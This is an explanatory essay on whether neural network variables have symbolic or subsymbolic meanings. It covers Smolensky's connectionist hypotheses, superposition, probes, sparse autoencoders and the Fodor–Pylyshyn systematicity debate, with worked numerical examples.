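# Symbolic and subsymbolic interpretations of neural network variables, and what it takes for them to stand for something

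## What network variables, symbols and features are

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple elements that pass numbers to one another. Between its input and its output, it computes many intermediate numbers. People who study networks often say that these numbers mean something, for example that one of them tracks the tense of a verb, or that a pattern across many of them stands for Paris. Researchers have disputed since the 1980s whether such statements are true and what would make them true. Some hold that the meaning is supplied by whoever analyses the network. The dispute began among cognitive scientists, when connectionists proposed networks of simple units as an alternative to the older, symbolic tradition, which described thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules. The question has since returned in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies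 the internal computations of trained networks, because researchers there report patterns inside language models that they can label in plain English.

### Units, weights and hidden units

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) describes a network as a large set of units, each of which has a number called its activation value. Units influence one another through connections, each with a strength called its weight. One unit's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. In a common design, a unit adds up the influences it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. This function is often a ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a unit receives activations of 3 and 1 through weights of 0.5 and −1, the total is 0.5, and that becomes the unit's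 value. If the activations are 1 and 1 with the same weights, the total is −0.5 and the unit's value is zero.

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a group of units holds at one moment. It is also a point in activation space, which has one axis for each unit. A language model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), produces an activation vector at every layer for every token it processes.

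Designers decide what the input and output units encode, but not what the hidden units between them encode. During training, a learning procedure compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The training examples specify the desired output, but nobody "tells" the hidden units, in Smolensky's word, what their values should be. If a hidden unit ends up active whenever a text is in French, someone has to discover this by examining the trained network.

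Single units may not be the right place to look for meanings. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that if a model's word vectors are multiplied by a random invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, the model computes the same thing even though the entries of every word vector have changed. It makes little sense to ask what the seventh number in such a layer means, because nothing singles out the seventh axis. A layer where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately does have axes that are singled out, which Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. Training may align meanings with those axes, though it need not. The wider term "network variable" is therefore useful for any quantity in a network that can take different values and that someone could interpret, whether it is a unit, a direction in activation space, or a subspace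 of several dimensions.

### Symbols, vehicles and contents

A symbol here is something that refers to a thing outside the system and that rules manipulate according to form. Smolensky states both properties when he describes the tradition he opposes. For example, a program that reasons about families might contain the expression PARENT(ANN, BOB) and a rule that turns any expression PARENT(x, y) into CHILD(y, x). ANN refers to Ann, but the rule moves it from the first slot to the second because of the expression's form, and would do so whatever ANN referred to.

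Something can have either mark without the other. The height of the mercury in a thermometer indicates a temperature, but no rule manipulates it as part of an expression. Counters in an abstract game are moved according to strict rules but refer to nothing. The same could be true of a network variable. Smolensky calls the activity of a single unit a "subsymbol". It is a fine-grained constituent of what the symbolic tradition would treat as one symbol, and only numerical operations act on it. He also distinguishes the conceptual level of description, which uses the concepts people consciously use for a task, from the subconceptual level, which uses units and connections.

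Philosophers distinguish between the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing inside the system that does the representing, and its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are vehicles and the territory is content. In an image classifier, the vehicle might be the activation of some unit and the content might be fur. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adds that vehicles causally interact with one another and finally produce the behaviour, while content lets us make sense of that chain of causes.

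Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for the part of a network that represents something (the vehicle) and for what it represents (the content). The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two founding papers of the field. In a 2020 paper on circuits, Olah and colleagues write that weights connect features, which can only be true of something inside a network, but elsewhere they list heads, which are parts of dogs, among "dog related features". Elhage and colleagues mostly mean properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they also call curve detectors a feature. Using one word for both blurs two lines of research. One is about content, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things, and the other is about vehicles, such as whether it does so with single units or with directions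 across many units. An answer to one does not settle the other.

Explicit definitions of "feature" also differ. Elhage and colleagues consider three. A feature might be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". It might be any property that humans can understand, but that would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model has found and nobody yet understands. They provisionally define a feature as a property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably set aside a unit, and concede that this is slightly circular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as simply a subspace, and treats whether it means anything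 as a further empirical question. A direction that predicts French text perfectly but has no effect on what the model does would therefore be a feature under Joshi and colleagues' definition but not under Barez and colleagues'.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) avoids some of the confusion by using separate terms for the pattern in the input (the feature), the direction that encodes it (the feature vector) and the strength with which it is present (the feature activation). For most purposes, two terms are enough. A learned feature is a direction that an analyst has found in a trained network and interpreted, and a property is what the feature is about.

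### Directions and superposition

Behind most talk of learned features stands the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network encodes properties as directions in activation space, so that an activation vector h is roughly a sum

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

in which each φ is a direction and each α is the strength of the corresponding property in the current input. To read a strength back, one takes the dot product of h with the direction: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction. A large dot product with it indicates that the model treats the input as centrally about the bridge, which is not the same as a large amount of bridge. The hypothesis does not make the properties themselves simple. Whether a text concerns a bridge is a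 very nonlinear function of its words, and only the step from strengths to activation vector is linear. Elhage and colleagues expect networks to favour this format because each layer begins by taking weighted sums, and a weighted sum can pick out a direction in a single step.

How much of this is true depends on the version of the claim. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which directions are the best description of all concepts, from a weak one, in which they work for some. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" that all features in transformers, the architecture of current language models, are linear, universal and disentangled directions. It accepts, however, that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that definitions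 are inconsistent across studies and proposes that any such claim specify the model, the location in it, the target feature and the data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use such directions to encode more features than they have dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, because when one is active, the dot products for others are no longer exactly zero. Interference is rare if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features of varying importance into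 two dimensions and then reconstruct them, with a cut-off that set negative outputs to zero. When the features were nearly always active, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, in pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. In related runs, networks without the cut-off never stored more features than they had dimensions.

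Superposition would explain why so many units in language models are polysemantic, or active for several unrelated properties. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of units, even if later layers must be able to read each feature linearly. This proof only establishes what is possible, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because units can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own.

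### A worked example: three features in two units

The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues explain that if the features are equally important and equally sparse, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Suppose the three properties are that a text mentions a bridge, is in French, and contains a date, and that their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). For five texts, the table gives the values of the two units and the three dot products, to one decimal place. An arrow marks the effect of the cut-off at zero.

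| Text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Bridge | French | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge only | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 → 0 | −0.5 → 0 |
| French only | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 → 0 | 1 | −0.5 → 0 |
| Date only | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 → 0 | −0.5 → 0 | 1 |
| Bridge and French | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 → 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the French text, the dot product with the French direction is (−0.5)(−0.5) + (0.87)(0.87), which is 1 apart from rounding. The dot products with the other two directions are −0.5, and the cut-off removes them. The same happens in the other rows with a single property, so each feature can be read without interference from the others.

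Yet no unit belongs to one feature. Unit 2 is positive for French and negative for dates. Unit 1 comes closest to representing a single feature, since only a bridge makes it positive, but French and dates each move it to −0.5, and the readings of both depend on it. Someone who saw only that unit 1 was at −0.5 could not tell whether the text was in French or contained a date.

As the last two rows show, when two properties occur together, each reading drops to half its proper strength. When all three occur together, the directions cancel, and the vector is the same as for a text with none of them. The scheme works only because texts with more than one of these properties are rare.

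### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

The directions are given in the example, but in a trained network researchers have to find them. The oldest tool still in wide use is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a network's activation vectors while the network itself stays unchanged. This work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether a layer's activations contained the syntactic category of a word or the length of a sentence. If the probe is linear, the weights it learns are themselves a direction. A linear probe trained to tell French from the other two kinds of single-property text in the table would learn a direction close to (−0.5, 0.87). Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, where a model declines harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows that refusal can be decoded there, but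 not that the model represents it there, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

Probes need labels, so the researcher must already know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It is a second, smaller network that takes in activation vectors h and learns to rewrite each as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns h into a long list z of strengths, usually several times longer than h itself, with a cut-off at zero in the basic design. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a direction of its own and adds up the results to give a reconstruction ĥ. Training then minimises

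‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and the second is a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero. A larger λ means fewer active directions and a worse reconstruction.

An analyst or an automated pipeline assigns meanings only after that procedure, by collecting the passages that activate a direction most strongly and summarising what they have in common (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). One can also list the output words that the direction favours. For one learned feature in the survey, the passages include a text on how cooking alters starch, and the favoured words include "food" and "products", which suggests a label such as "food".

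Probes and dictionaries rely on correlation, whereas an intervention deliberately changes an internal value to see how behaviour changes. Ablation removes a value, often by setting it to zero. Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, and steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation vector. In the triangle, adding (−0.5, 0.87) to an empty vector makes the French reading 1, whatever the text. Ablating unit 1 removes the bridge reading but also lowers the French reading from 1 to 0.76, so the effects of ablating a single unit can be hard to interpret. Interventions support stronger claims than probes do, but those claims are still limited. According to Joshi and colleagues, if steering produces refusals, a researcher can conclude that a change at this place alters refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.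 Barez and colleagues likewise warn that a direction that controls refusal may be only one of several structures involved in it.

### Three questions about the variables

People who argue about what network variables mean are often arguing about different questions. One is how fine-grained the meanings are. The three properties in the triangle are ordinary concepts with ordinary names, but only by stipulation. The variables of a real network might have meanings much finer than any concept a person would use for the task.

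Another question is whether network variables enter into symbol structures, with operations that respect those structures, or are only added together. The sum in the triangle can record that a text mentions a bridge and is in French, but not which of two people in a sentence is the parent and which is the child. A symbol system records this by having separate slots for parent and child.

Both of these assume that the variables have meanings. Williams and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers sometimes call any intermediate activation pattern a "representation", whereas philosophers reserve the word for an internal component whose function is to carry information about something external and so to drive appropriate behaviour. A direction could pass every probe test for French without having that function, so passing such tests doesn't settle whether network variables stand for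 anything at all.

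## The subsymbolic view: single units stand for features finer than concepts

Smolensky's 1988 article is the classic statement of the view that network variables have meanings finer than concepts. He presents the view as a series of numbered hypotheses, some of which he states only to reject. The same issue of the journal includes more than thirty commentaries and his reply. Smolensky aims to say what connectionists would have to believe for their models of the mind to be a real alternative to symbolic ones. He does not claim to show that connectionist models succeed. He calls the preference for them a hunch, expects a serious empirical test to take at least a decade, and writes in the reply that their power is "essentially completely unknown".

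### Rules and intuition

Smolensky starts from the difference between following instructions and having a skill. A physics student who has just learned a rule can recall it, check that it applies and carry it out step by step. This takes little experience, because the rule is a sentence whose words name concepts the student can think about. Science and law rely on knowledge in this form, since many people must be able to use it and check one another's conclusions. Smolensky calls the mental machinery that follows such instructions the conscious rule interpreter, and accepts that an ordinary computer program is a good model of it.

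Experienced physicists often see an answer without recalling any rule, and native speakers form sentences without consulting a grammar. Smolensky attributes these abilities, along with perception, practised movement and nearly all other skilled performance, to an "intuitive processor". The symbolic tradition assumed that this processor works like the rule interpreter, but outside awareness. Smolensky names this assumption the unconscious rule interpretation hypothesis (hypothesis 4) and divides it into two claims. The claim about processing is that intuition consists in carrying out language-like rules one after another. The claim about meaning is that the symbols in those rules refer to essentially the same concepts that people use when they think about the task consciously.

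Smolensky rejects both claims, for reasons he attributes to connectionists in general. AI programs based on the hypothesis had turned out brittle compared with human experts, writing down common sense as rules seemed impractical, and the hypothesis had contributed almost nothing to understanding how the brain represents knowledge. These complaints concern research up to 1988, so better rules might still have done better. He adds, however, that several leading connectionists had themselves made long and serious attempts to make the hypothesis work.

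### Simple operations and complicated meanings

In place of the claim about processing, Smolensky puts the connectionist dynamical system hypothesis (8a). The state of the intuitive processor at any moment is an activation vector, and an equation determines how it changes over time. The weights in that equation are the processor's knowledge. Smolensky, in *Subsymbolic Computation Theory for the Human Intuitive Processor* (2012), gives a typical equation:

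da_k/dt = σ(Σ_j W_kj a_j) − a_k

Here a_k is the activation of unit k, W_kj is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit k, and σ is a function, usually nonlinear, that can keep activations within limits. Each unit's activation moves continuously towards σ of its weighted input. Symbolic programs constantly test whether two items are of the same type and assign values to variables, but the equation has no step that does either.

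The equation also doesn't specify what a_k means. The simplest proposal is that each unit means roughly what a word means, and that the weight between two units reflects how closely their concepts are associated. Smolensky calls this the conceptual unit hypothesis (9). Researchers still took it seriously in 1988, and a group of connectionists at Rochester built models on it. Smolensky grants that activation spreading among such units may explain how quickly people name words, or how context affects which letters they perceive. He denies that it could explain how people answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical, because he thinks the network could not feasibly represent the structures involved.

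Active units for ANN, BOB and PARENT do not determine whether Ann is Bob's parent or Bob is Ann's. A designer could add one unit for every possible fact of this kind, but for a thousand people the parent relation alone would need 999,000 units, each with its own connections.

Smolensky argues against the conceptual unit hypothesis on the grounds that skilled thought is extremely complicated when described in terms of concepts, so something in a model of it has to be complicated too. In a symbolic program the meanings are simple, but the operations can be as complex as the programmer likes. A rule can search a list, copy a structure or test a condition. The units of hypothesis 8a can only add up weighted inputs and apply one fixed function, so if their meanings were as simple as those of words, nothing in the model would account for the complexity. Smolensky therefore gives up the word-like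 meanings and keeps the operations simple. The Rochester group instead kept the word-like meanings and gave their units more power, so that some of them ran a few lines of code with if-then branches.

Under the resulting subconceptual unit hypothesis (8b), the items in the intuitive processor that have the meanings of conscious concepts are complex patterns of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Two patterns can then interact in complicated ways, although each unit does something very simple.

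This hypothesis does not by itself imply that single units mean anything. In the triangle, for example, three patterns share two units, but neither unit stands for a property finer than bridge, French or date. Smolensky also makes a stronger claim in the article's abstract, that the numerical variables themselves correspond to fine-grained features below the level of conscious concepts. On that view, each unit has its own meaning, and a concept is a combination of these meanings. This stronger claim needs support from examples.

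### Sounds smaller than words

One of Smolensky's examples is Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 model of the English past tense, which takes the sound of a verb's root form and produces the sound of its past tense. In terms of concepts, the task is to get from "go" to "went". The model's units stand for phonetic features in context, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", where roundedness concerns the lips and the other two terms concern the position of the tongue. The model represents "go" as a large pattern over these features, which ordinary speakers don't use when they think about verbs.

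The choice of features matters because it largely determines how the model generalises. Unlike symbols, activation vectors can be more or less similar, and what the model learns about one verb carries over to verbs with similar vectors. Smolensky uses this to explain why children who correctly said "went" often later say "goed". At first the child's connections have to produce "went" and the past tenses of only a few other verbs, most of them irregular. As the child learns many regular verbs, strong new connections favour endings in -ed, and the old connections are no longer enough to produce "went". If the child had stored a separate rule that the past tense of "go" is "went", it would be puzzling that the rule stopped working.

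These features are finer than words, but the model's designers chose them, borrowing them from linguistic theory and adapting them in ways that Smolensky describes as somewhat ad hoc. In their commentary, Chandrasekaran, Goel and Allemang argue that if the model performs well, the choice of features deserves as much credit as the network. The model therefore shows that a network can compute with features below the level of words, but not that it would learn such features through training. Smolensky mentions two other ways to find subconceptual features: analysing the hidden units of trained networks, and working backwards from human behaviour, such as similarity judgements. He reports at best modest success with any of the three methods.

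### Cup with coffee minus cup without coffee

Smolensky takes his best-known example from Zenon Pylyshyn, a defender of the symbolic approach. In a 1984 debate, Pylyshyn suggested that one could find a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee. Smolensky carries out the subtraction on an imagined set of units. In the table, 1 marks an active unit. Smolensky names the first six features. The last two features and the columns for the can complete a comparison that he leaves to the reader.

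| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without | Difference | Can with coffee | Can without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown liquid with flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
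| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown granules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Metal container | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each difference could be considered the representation of coffee, but the two vectors are not the same. Subtracting the empty cup leaves a hot brown liquid in the shape of a cup, while subtracting the empty can leaves granules. The vectors share only the burnt odour, so their dot product is 1, compared with 5 for the cup version with itself. Smolensky says that one could equally start from a tree with coffee or a man with coffee and get a different vector again.

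In the symbolic expressions WITH(CUP, COFFEE) and WITH(CAN, COFFEE), the symbol COFFEE is the same and only its neighbours differ. In a subsymbolic representation, the activities of the units that make up the coffee pattern change from one context to another. Smolensky writes in his statement 23 that a symbol's context consists of other symbols around it in the symbolic paradigm, and of subsymbols inside it in the subsymbolic paradigm.

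The division into coffee and cup is also only approximate. The feature "brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to neither alone, since it depends on both being together. Smolensky still counts the patterns as constituents of the whole, and offers them as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's charge that connectionist states lack constituent structure. The coffee vectors have a family resemblance that leads to similar effects on later processing, so he thinks their approximate sameness plays nearly the same role as the exact sameness of the symbol COFFEE. To settle the separate question of what makes any of them about coffee, he asks how well the system's states help it meet its goals.

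### What a single unit means

Smolensky admits that the coffee features are too coarse, because "hot liquid" is a concept anyone can use. He says the features should be subconceptual. It is harder to say what such features would be in a network that has learned its own hidden units.

In their commentary, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, propose that a hidden unit at a particular level of activity represents the set of all inputs that produce that level. By this definition, unit 1 of the triangle at an activity of −0.5 represents texts that are either in French or contain a date, but not both. The brothers point out that such a set need not correspond to a feature that stays the same across contexts. A unit can therefore have an interpretation without detecting anything like roundedness or a burnt odour.

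Smolensky agrees, and adds that the hidden units of trained networks tend to depend on context much more than the coffee example suggests. As a result, he says, the processes are clean at the level of units, but the interpretations are clean only at the level of patterns, where the processes are hard to compute.

This concession weakens the claim that units stand for features finer than concepts. If a unit's meaning is whatever set of inputs activates it, every unit has a meaning, however arbitrary the set. A set such as "in French or containing a date" is an odd combination of the concepts French and date, and is no finer than they are. To support the claim, one would have to show that the inputs in each unit's set share some smaller-scale feature, as they do for the past-tense units, and that concepts are made up of such features.

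### Why descriptions in terms of concepts fall short

Smolensky's third hypothesis is that complete, formal and precise descriptions of the intuitive processor are generally tractable only at the subconceptual level (8c). A description in terms of concepts can still be true, but it will fall short in at least one of three ways. It may be incomplete, covering only some aspects of the processing; informal, describing complex behaviour qualitatively; or imprecise, holding only as an approximation or under idealised conditions.

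The reason lies in the nonlinear function σ. Suppose that a network has n units and that an analyst has identified n independent patterns, one for each of n concepts. Let c be the list of strengths with which these patterns are present, and let P be the matrix that turns strengths into unit activations, so that a = Pc. If the network is linear, σ leaves its input unchanged, and the equation for the units becomes an equation for the concepts:

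dc/dt = (P⁻¹WP)c − c

It has the same form as before, with concepts in place of units and P⁻¹WP in place of the weights. Smolensky accepts that in a purely linear network the two levels obey laws of the same kind. The subconceptual level then has no special status. If σ is nonlinear, the equation is

dc/dt = P⁻¹σ(WPc) − c

Calculating how the strength of one concept changes now requires converting all the concept strengths into unit activations, applying σ to every unit and converting the result back. The effects of different concepts no longer simply add together. If a unit has a threshold of 1 and two patterns contribute 0.6 each, the unit responds only when both are present. Treating each concept as a fixed pattern is also an idealisation, since the pattern for coffee varies with the container.

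The second equation is still exact, and it has only concept strengths on its left side. Dietrich and Fields object along these lines in their commentary, and in reply Smolensky stresses the word "tractable". He grants that an exact description in terms of concepts may exist in principle, but asks whether such a description is usable enough for building models, making predictions and giving explanations. In the article, however, he sums up his three hypotheses with the stronger claim that the intuitive processor "does not admit" a complete, formal and precise description at the conceptual level.

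### A network with no unit for bathrooms

Two small networks show how descriptions in terms of concepts can be useful but still fall short. To build one of them, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features, such as whether a room has a window or a toilet. They gave the network one unit per feature and set the weights from the statistics of the answers, so that units for features that tended to occur together activated each other.

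If a user holds the units for ceiling and oven active, the network settles into a state where the units for coffee cup and coffee pot are active and those for fireplace and computer are not. In effect, the network infers that the room is a kitchen, although it has no unit for kitchens, bathrooms or offices.

Smolensky explains this with a quantity called harmony, which measures how well a state fits the connections. Its main part is

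H = ½ Σ_k Σ_j a_k W_kj a_j

so two active units raise the harmony if the weight between them is positive and lower it if the weight is negative. As the network runs, it moves to states of higher harmony. One can picture harmony as the height of a landscape over all possible states. The landscape has a peak for a typical bathroom and others for a typical office and the remaining kinds of room. A bathroom without a bathtub lies distinctly lower than the bathroom peak, so a state near the peak tends to acquire a bathtub.

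Psychologists would say that someone who makes such inferences has a schema for bathrooms, a stored packet of knowledge with default values. Smolensky says the network behaves as though it had one. The landscape around the peak also captures dependencies between features that are hard to capture with symbolic schemata. But the network contains no separate bathroom schema. He calls the talk of schemata informal, approximate, and possibly only metaphorical.

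The example supports the claim that a concept can be present in a network without a unit of its own, but not the claim that units stand for something finer than conscious concepts. Toilets, ovens and windows are ordinary concepts that the people in the study consciously used to describe rooms. For these concepts, the network fits the one-unit-one-concept hypothesis that Smolensky rejects. He himself says elsewhere in the article that the subconceptual level of existing models seemed rather close in meaning to the conceptual level.

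### A network that obeys Ohm's law under ideal conditions

Riley and Smolensky built the other network to answer questions about one simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a certain resistance increases. They put in its knowledge by hand. One set of units records whether each quantity in the circuit has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Another set contains units that Smolensky calls knowledge atoms, each corresponding to a combination of such changes that the laws of physics allow.

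Ohm's law, V = IR, relates voltage, current and resistance. Of the 27 ways in which three quantities can each go up, go down or stay the same, the law allows 13. The network spreads the law over the atoms for these 13 combinations, so no single unit contains it. Each atom acts as a soft constraint, which other constraints can outweigh.

While the network answers a question, its units change their values hundreds of times. Occasionally, part of the network settles on part of the solution. These steps resemble those of someone applying rules, and they occur in essentially the same order as in a symbolic program that reasons forward from the given facts. If the problem has exactly one solution and the network has unlimited time, it provably gives the right answer. Ohm's law then describes its behaviour perfectly, as if the law were written into the network.

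The description fails outside those conditions. If the network has too little time, it may end up in a state that violates the law. If a user specifies that the resistance and the current both rise while the voltage falls, no state satisfies all the constraints, and the network settles into one that satisfies as many as it can. In standard logic, by contrast, anything follows from a contradiction. If information is missing, the network settles into one of the remaining solutions.

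Smolensky compares the network to a quantum system that looks Newtonian under the right conditions. A description in terms of Ohm's law gives the correct answers in the ideal case, while the equations for the units also predict what happens when time is short or the problem is badly posed. The network is therefore a good example of how a description can be imprecise in the sense of 8c. But the network is very small, and its designers knew the laws in advance and chose the units to fit them. It shows that a system that appears to follow rules can work this way, but whether human intuition does is a separate empirical question.

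### Machines that simulate each other

Smolensky argues that the symbolic and subsymbolic hypotheses are incompatible because they include claims about meaning as well as processing. He accepts that digital computers can run neural networks and that a suitable network can carry out the steps of a digital computer. He therefore calls the choice between machines a "nonissue", but he doesn't think this makes the dispute between the hypotheses empty.

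Suppose first that someone translates a symbolic program for understanding sentences into a network that preserves every step, and that the program's symbols refer to conscious concepts. The original program is then an exact and usable description of the network in terms of concepts, which contradicts 8c. Many defenders of symbolic models held that all valid connectionist models would turn out to be mere implementations of this kind (hypothesis 10). Smolensky does not claim to have refuted them, and says that if they are right, his research programme will have suffered a genuine defeat.

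In the opposite case, a digital computer simulates the past-tense network. The simulation is a program made of symbols, but Smolensky argues that this doesn't support the symbolic view, because of what the symbols denote. A symbol might denote the activation of unit 17 or the weight between units 17 and 40, but none denotes the word "went". The program fits hypothesis 4's claim about processing but not its claim about meaning, which requires symbols that refer to the concepts people consciously use for the task.

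The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine object that fine-grained meanings cannot be what sets connectionism apart, because many symbolic theories also use elements that no speaker is aware of. Phonologists analyse the meaningful parts of words into individual speech sounds, and some semanticists have analysed verbs such as "kill" into more basic components. Smolensky replies that by "the symbolic paradigm" he meant only models that satisfy both halves of hypothesis 4, and that he had explicitly left out much of linguistics. He treats meaning and processing as independent, which gives four kinds of model.

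| | Rules operate on symbols | Equations operate on numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Elements mean conscious concepts** | Symbolic paradigm (4) | One unit for each concept (9) |
| **Elements mean something finer** | Much of linguistics | Subsymbolic paradigm (8a–c) |

Smolensky's incompatibility argument concerns only two of these four, the symbolic and subsymbolic paradigms. He declines to argue against symbolic models with finer elements because that approach is unconstrained enough to include all the others as special cases, even a program that simulates a network. This is a fair reason not to expect a refutation, but it leaves a large gap. Anyone who believes that the mind manipulates symbols, and lets those symbols stand for phonetic features or other things below awareness, can accept everything he says about simulating networks.

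Antony and Levine also present Smolensky with a dilemma. If the constituents he finds in activity patterns help explain what a network does, then the network implements a symbolic process. If they do not, then symbolic theories get the right outputs for the wrong reasons and their explanations are "fantasy". He answers that a theory can be approximately right for a systematic reason. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, but it follows from quantum and relativistic physics as a limit for large masses and low speeds, which is why its explanations work. He calls this relation refinement, as opposed to implementation, in which the higher-level description holds exactly. For networks, the limits include unlimited units and processing time, and stored patterns that do not overlap. In the circuit model, for example, the laws provably hold when processing time is unlimited.

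Smolensky's later wording is less favourable to symbols. In the 2012 paper, he explains that he calls his programme subsymbolic rather than nonsymbolic because symbolic descriptions often approximate the functions that intuition computes, that is, how its outputs depend on its inputs. But he says the processes that compute those functions have no symbolic description. Antony and Levine had warned that a description must do more than get inputs and outputs right to count as approximately true. The 1988 reply to them depended on the coffee patterns playing a role in the processing itself.

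### Whether symbols would still exist

In *From connectionism to eliminativism* (1988), a commentary on Smolensky's article, Stich argues that if Smolensky is right, there are no mental symbols. He first interprets 8c as a claim about laws. On his reading, the exceptionless laws of cognition, which also cover what would happen in other circumstances, exist only at the subconceptual level, and generalisations about concepts are rough approximations that hold within limits.

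He then compares symbolic theories to the caloric theory of heat. In the eighteenth century Lavoisier explained heat by a fluid called caloric that permeated bodies. The theory supported productive research for decades, until the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, gave better predictions over a wider range. Scientists then concluded that caloric did not exist, rather than that it was molecular motion.

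The objects a theory describes may exist even if the theory is false. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody thinks Copernicus showed that planets do not exist. Stich admits that philosophers have no accepted test for when to reject a false theory's objects along with the theory, and that his own verdict is a judgement call based on how different the old objects are from anything in the new theory.

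In symbolic models, Stich says, symbols are discrete items that one can add, remove or move around. If someone who believed that a hippie touched a debutante comes to believe that he did not, the model adds a negation sign to an existing structure. If someone learns what an echidna is, the model adds a new symbol for echidnas. When a network learns either of these things, its weights change throughout. Stich expects that no identifiable group of elements will represent the hippie and the debutante both before and after the change, and that none will come to refer to echidnas. He thinks this makes symbols much more like caloric than like planets.

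Smolensky replies that Stich has drawn a strange lesson from the history of heat. He considers the kinetic theory a textbook case of a lower-level theory vindicating and refining a higher-level one, because it explained why the laws of thermodynamics hold. He concedes that if the lower-level theory is right, the higher-level one is false in a strictly literal sense. But he argues that the higher-level theory still has a place in science, because it provides the only available explanation for most phenomena in its domain.

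This answers the charge that symbolic theories would be worthless, but not the charge that symbols would not exist. Stich's argument was about caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, which was abandoned even though thermodynamics survived. Smolensky sets caloric aside with the phrase "whatever may have been the fate" of it. He also grants that the hard, stable symbols of the traditional theory are unlikely to emerge from networks, and expects something more abstract to take their place. He and Stich therefore largely agree on the facts about networks, but they disagree about whether a family of overlapping coffee patterns is close enough to the old symbol to count as the same thing under a better description.

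Smolensky does not directly answer Stich's reading of 8c, but his emphasis on tractability elsewhere in the reply is relevant to it. If exact laws about concepts exist but are too complicated for anyone to use, Stich cannot argue from their absence. Stich's remaining argument is his empirical prediction about echidnas. It would be wrong about any network in which an analyst could find a pattern that appears when the network learns about echidnas, plays the same role across contexts and affects what the network does.

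## The symbolic view: activation vectors carry symbol structures

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argue that a network without symbols cannot explain why anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They call this property of human thought systematicity, and contrast it with what people learn from a phrase book. A traveller who has memorised whole sentences may be able to say that John loves the girl without knowing how to say that the girl loves John.

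The symbolic explanation is that thoughts have constituents. If the thought that John loves the girl is an arrangement of parts for John, the girl and loving, then a mind that can form it already has everything it needs to think that the girl loves John. Suppose instead that a network has one unit for each whole thought. The two units share no parts, and a designer could include both or only one, so the design doesn't explain why people can always think both thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore argue that connectionists face a dilemma. If a network builds thoughts from constituents and processes them according to their arrangement, it merely implements a symbol system (Smolensky's hypothesis 10), and the symbolic theory is still the right theory of thinking. If it doesn't, it fails to explain systematicity.

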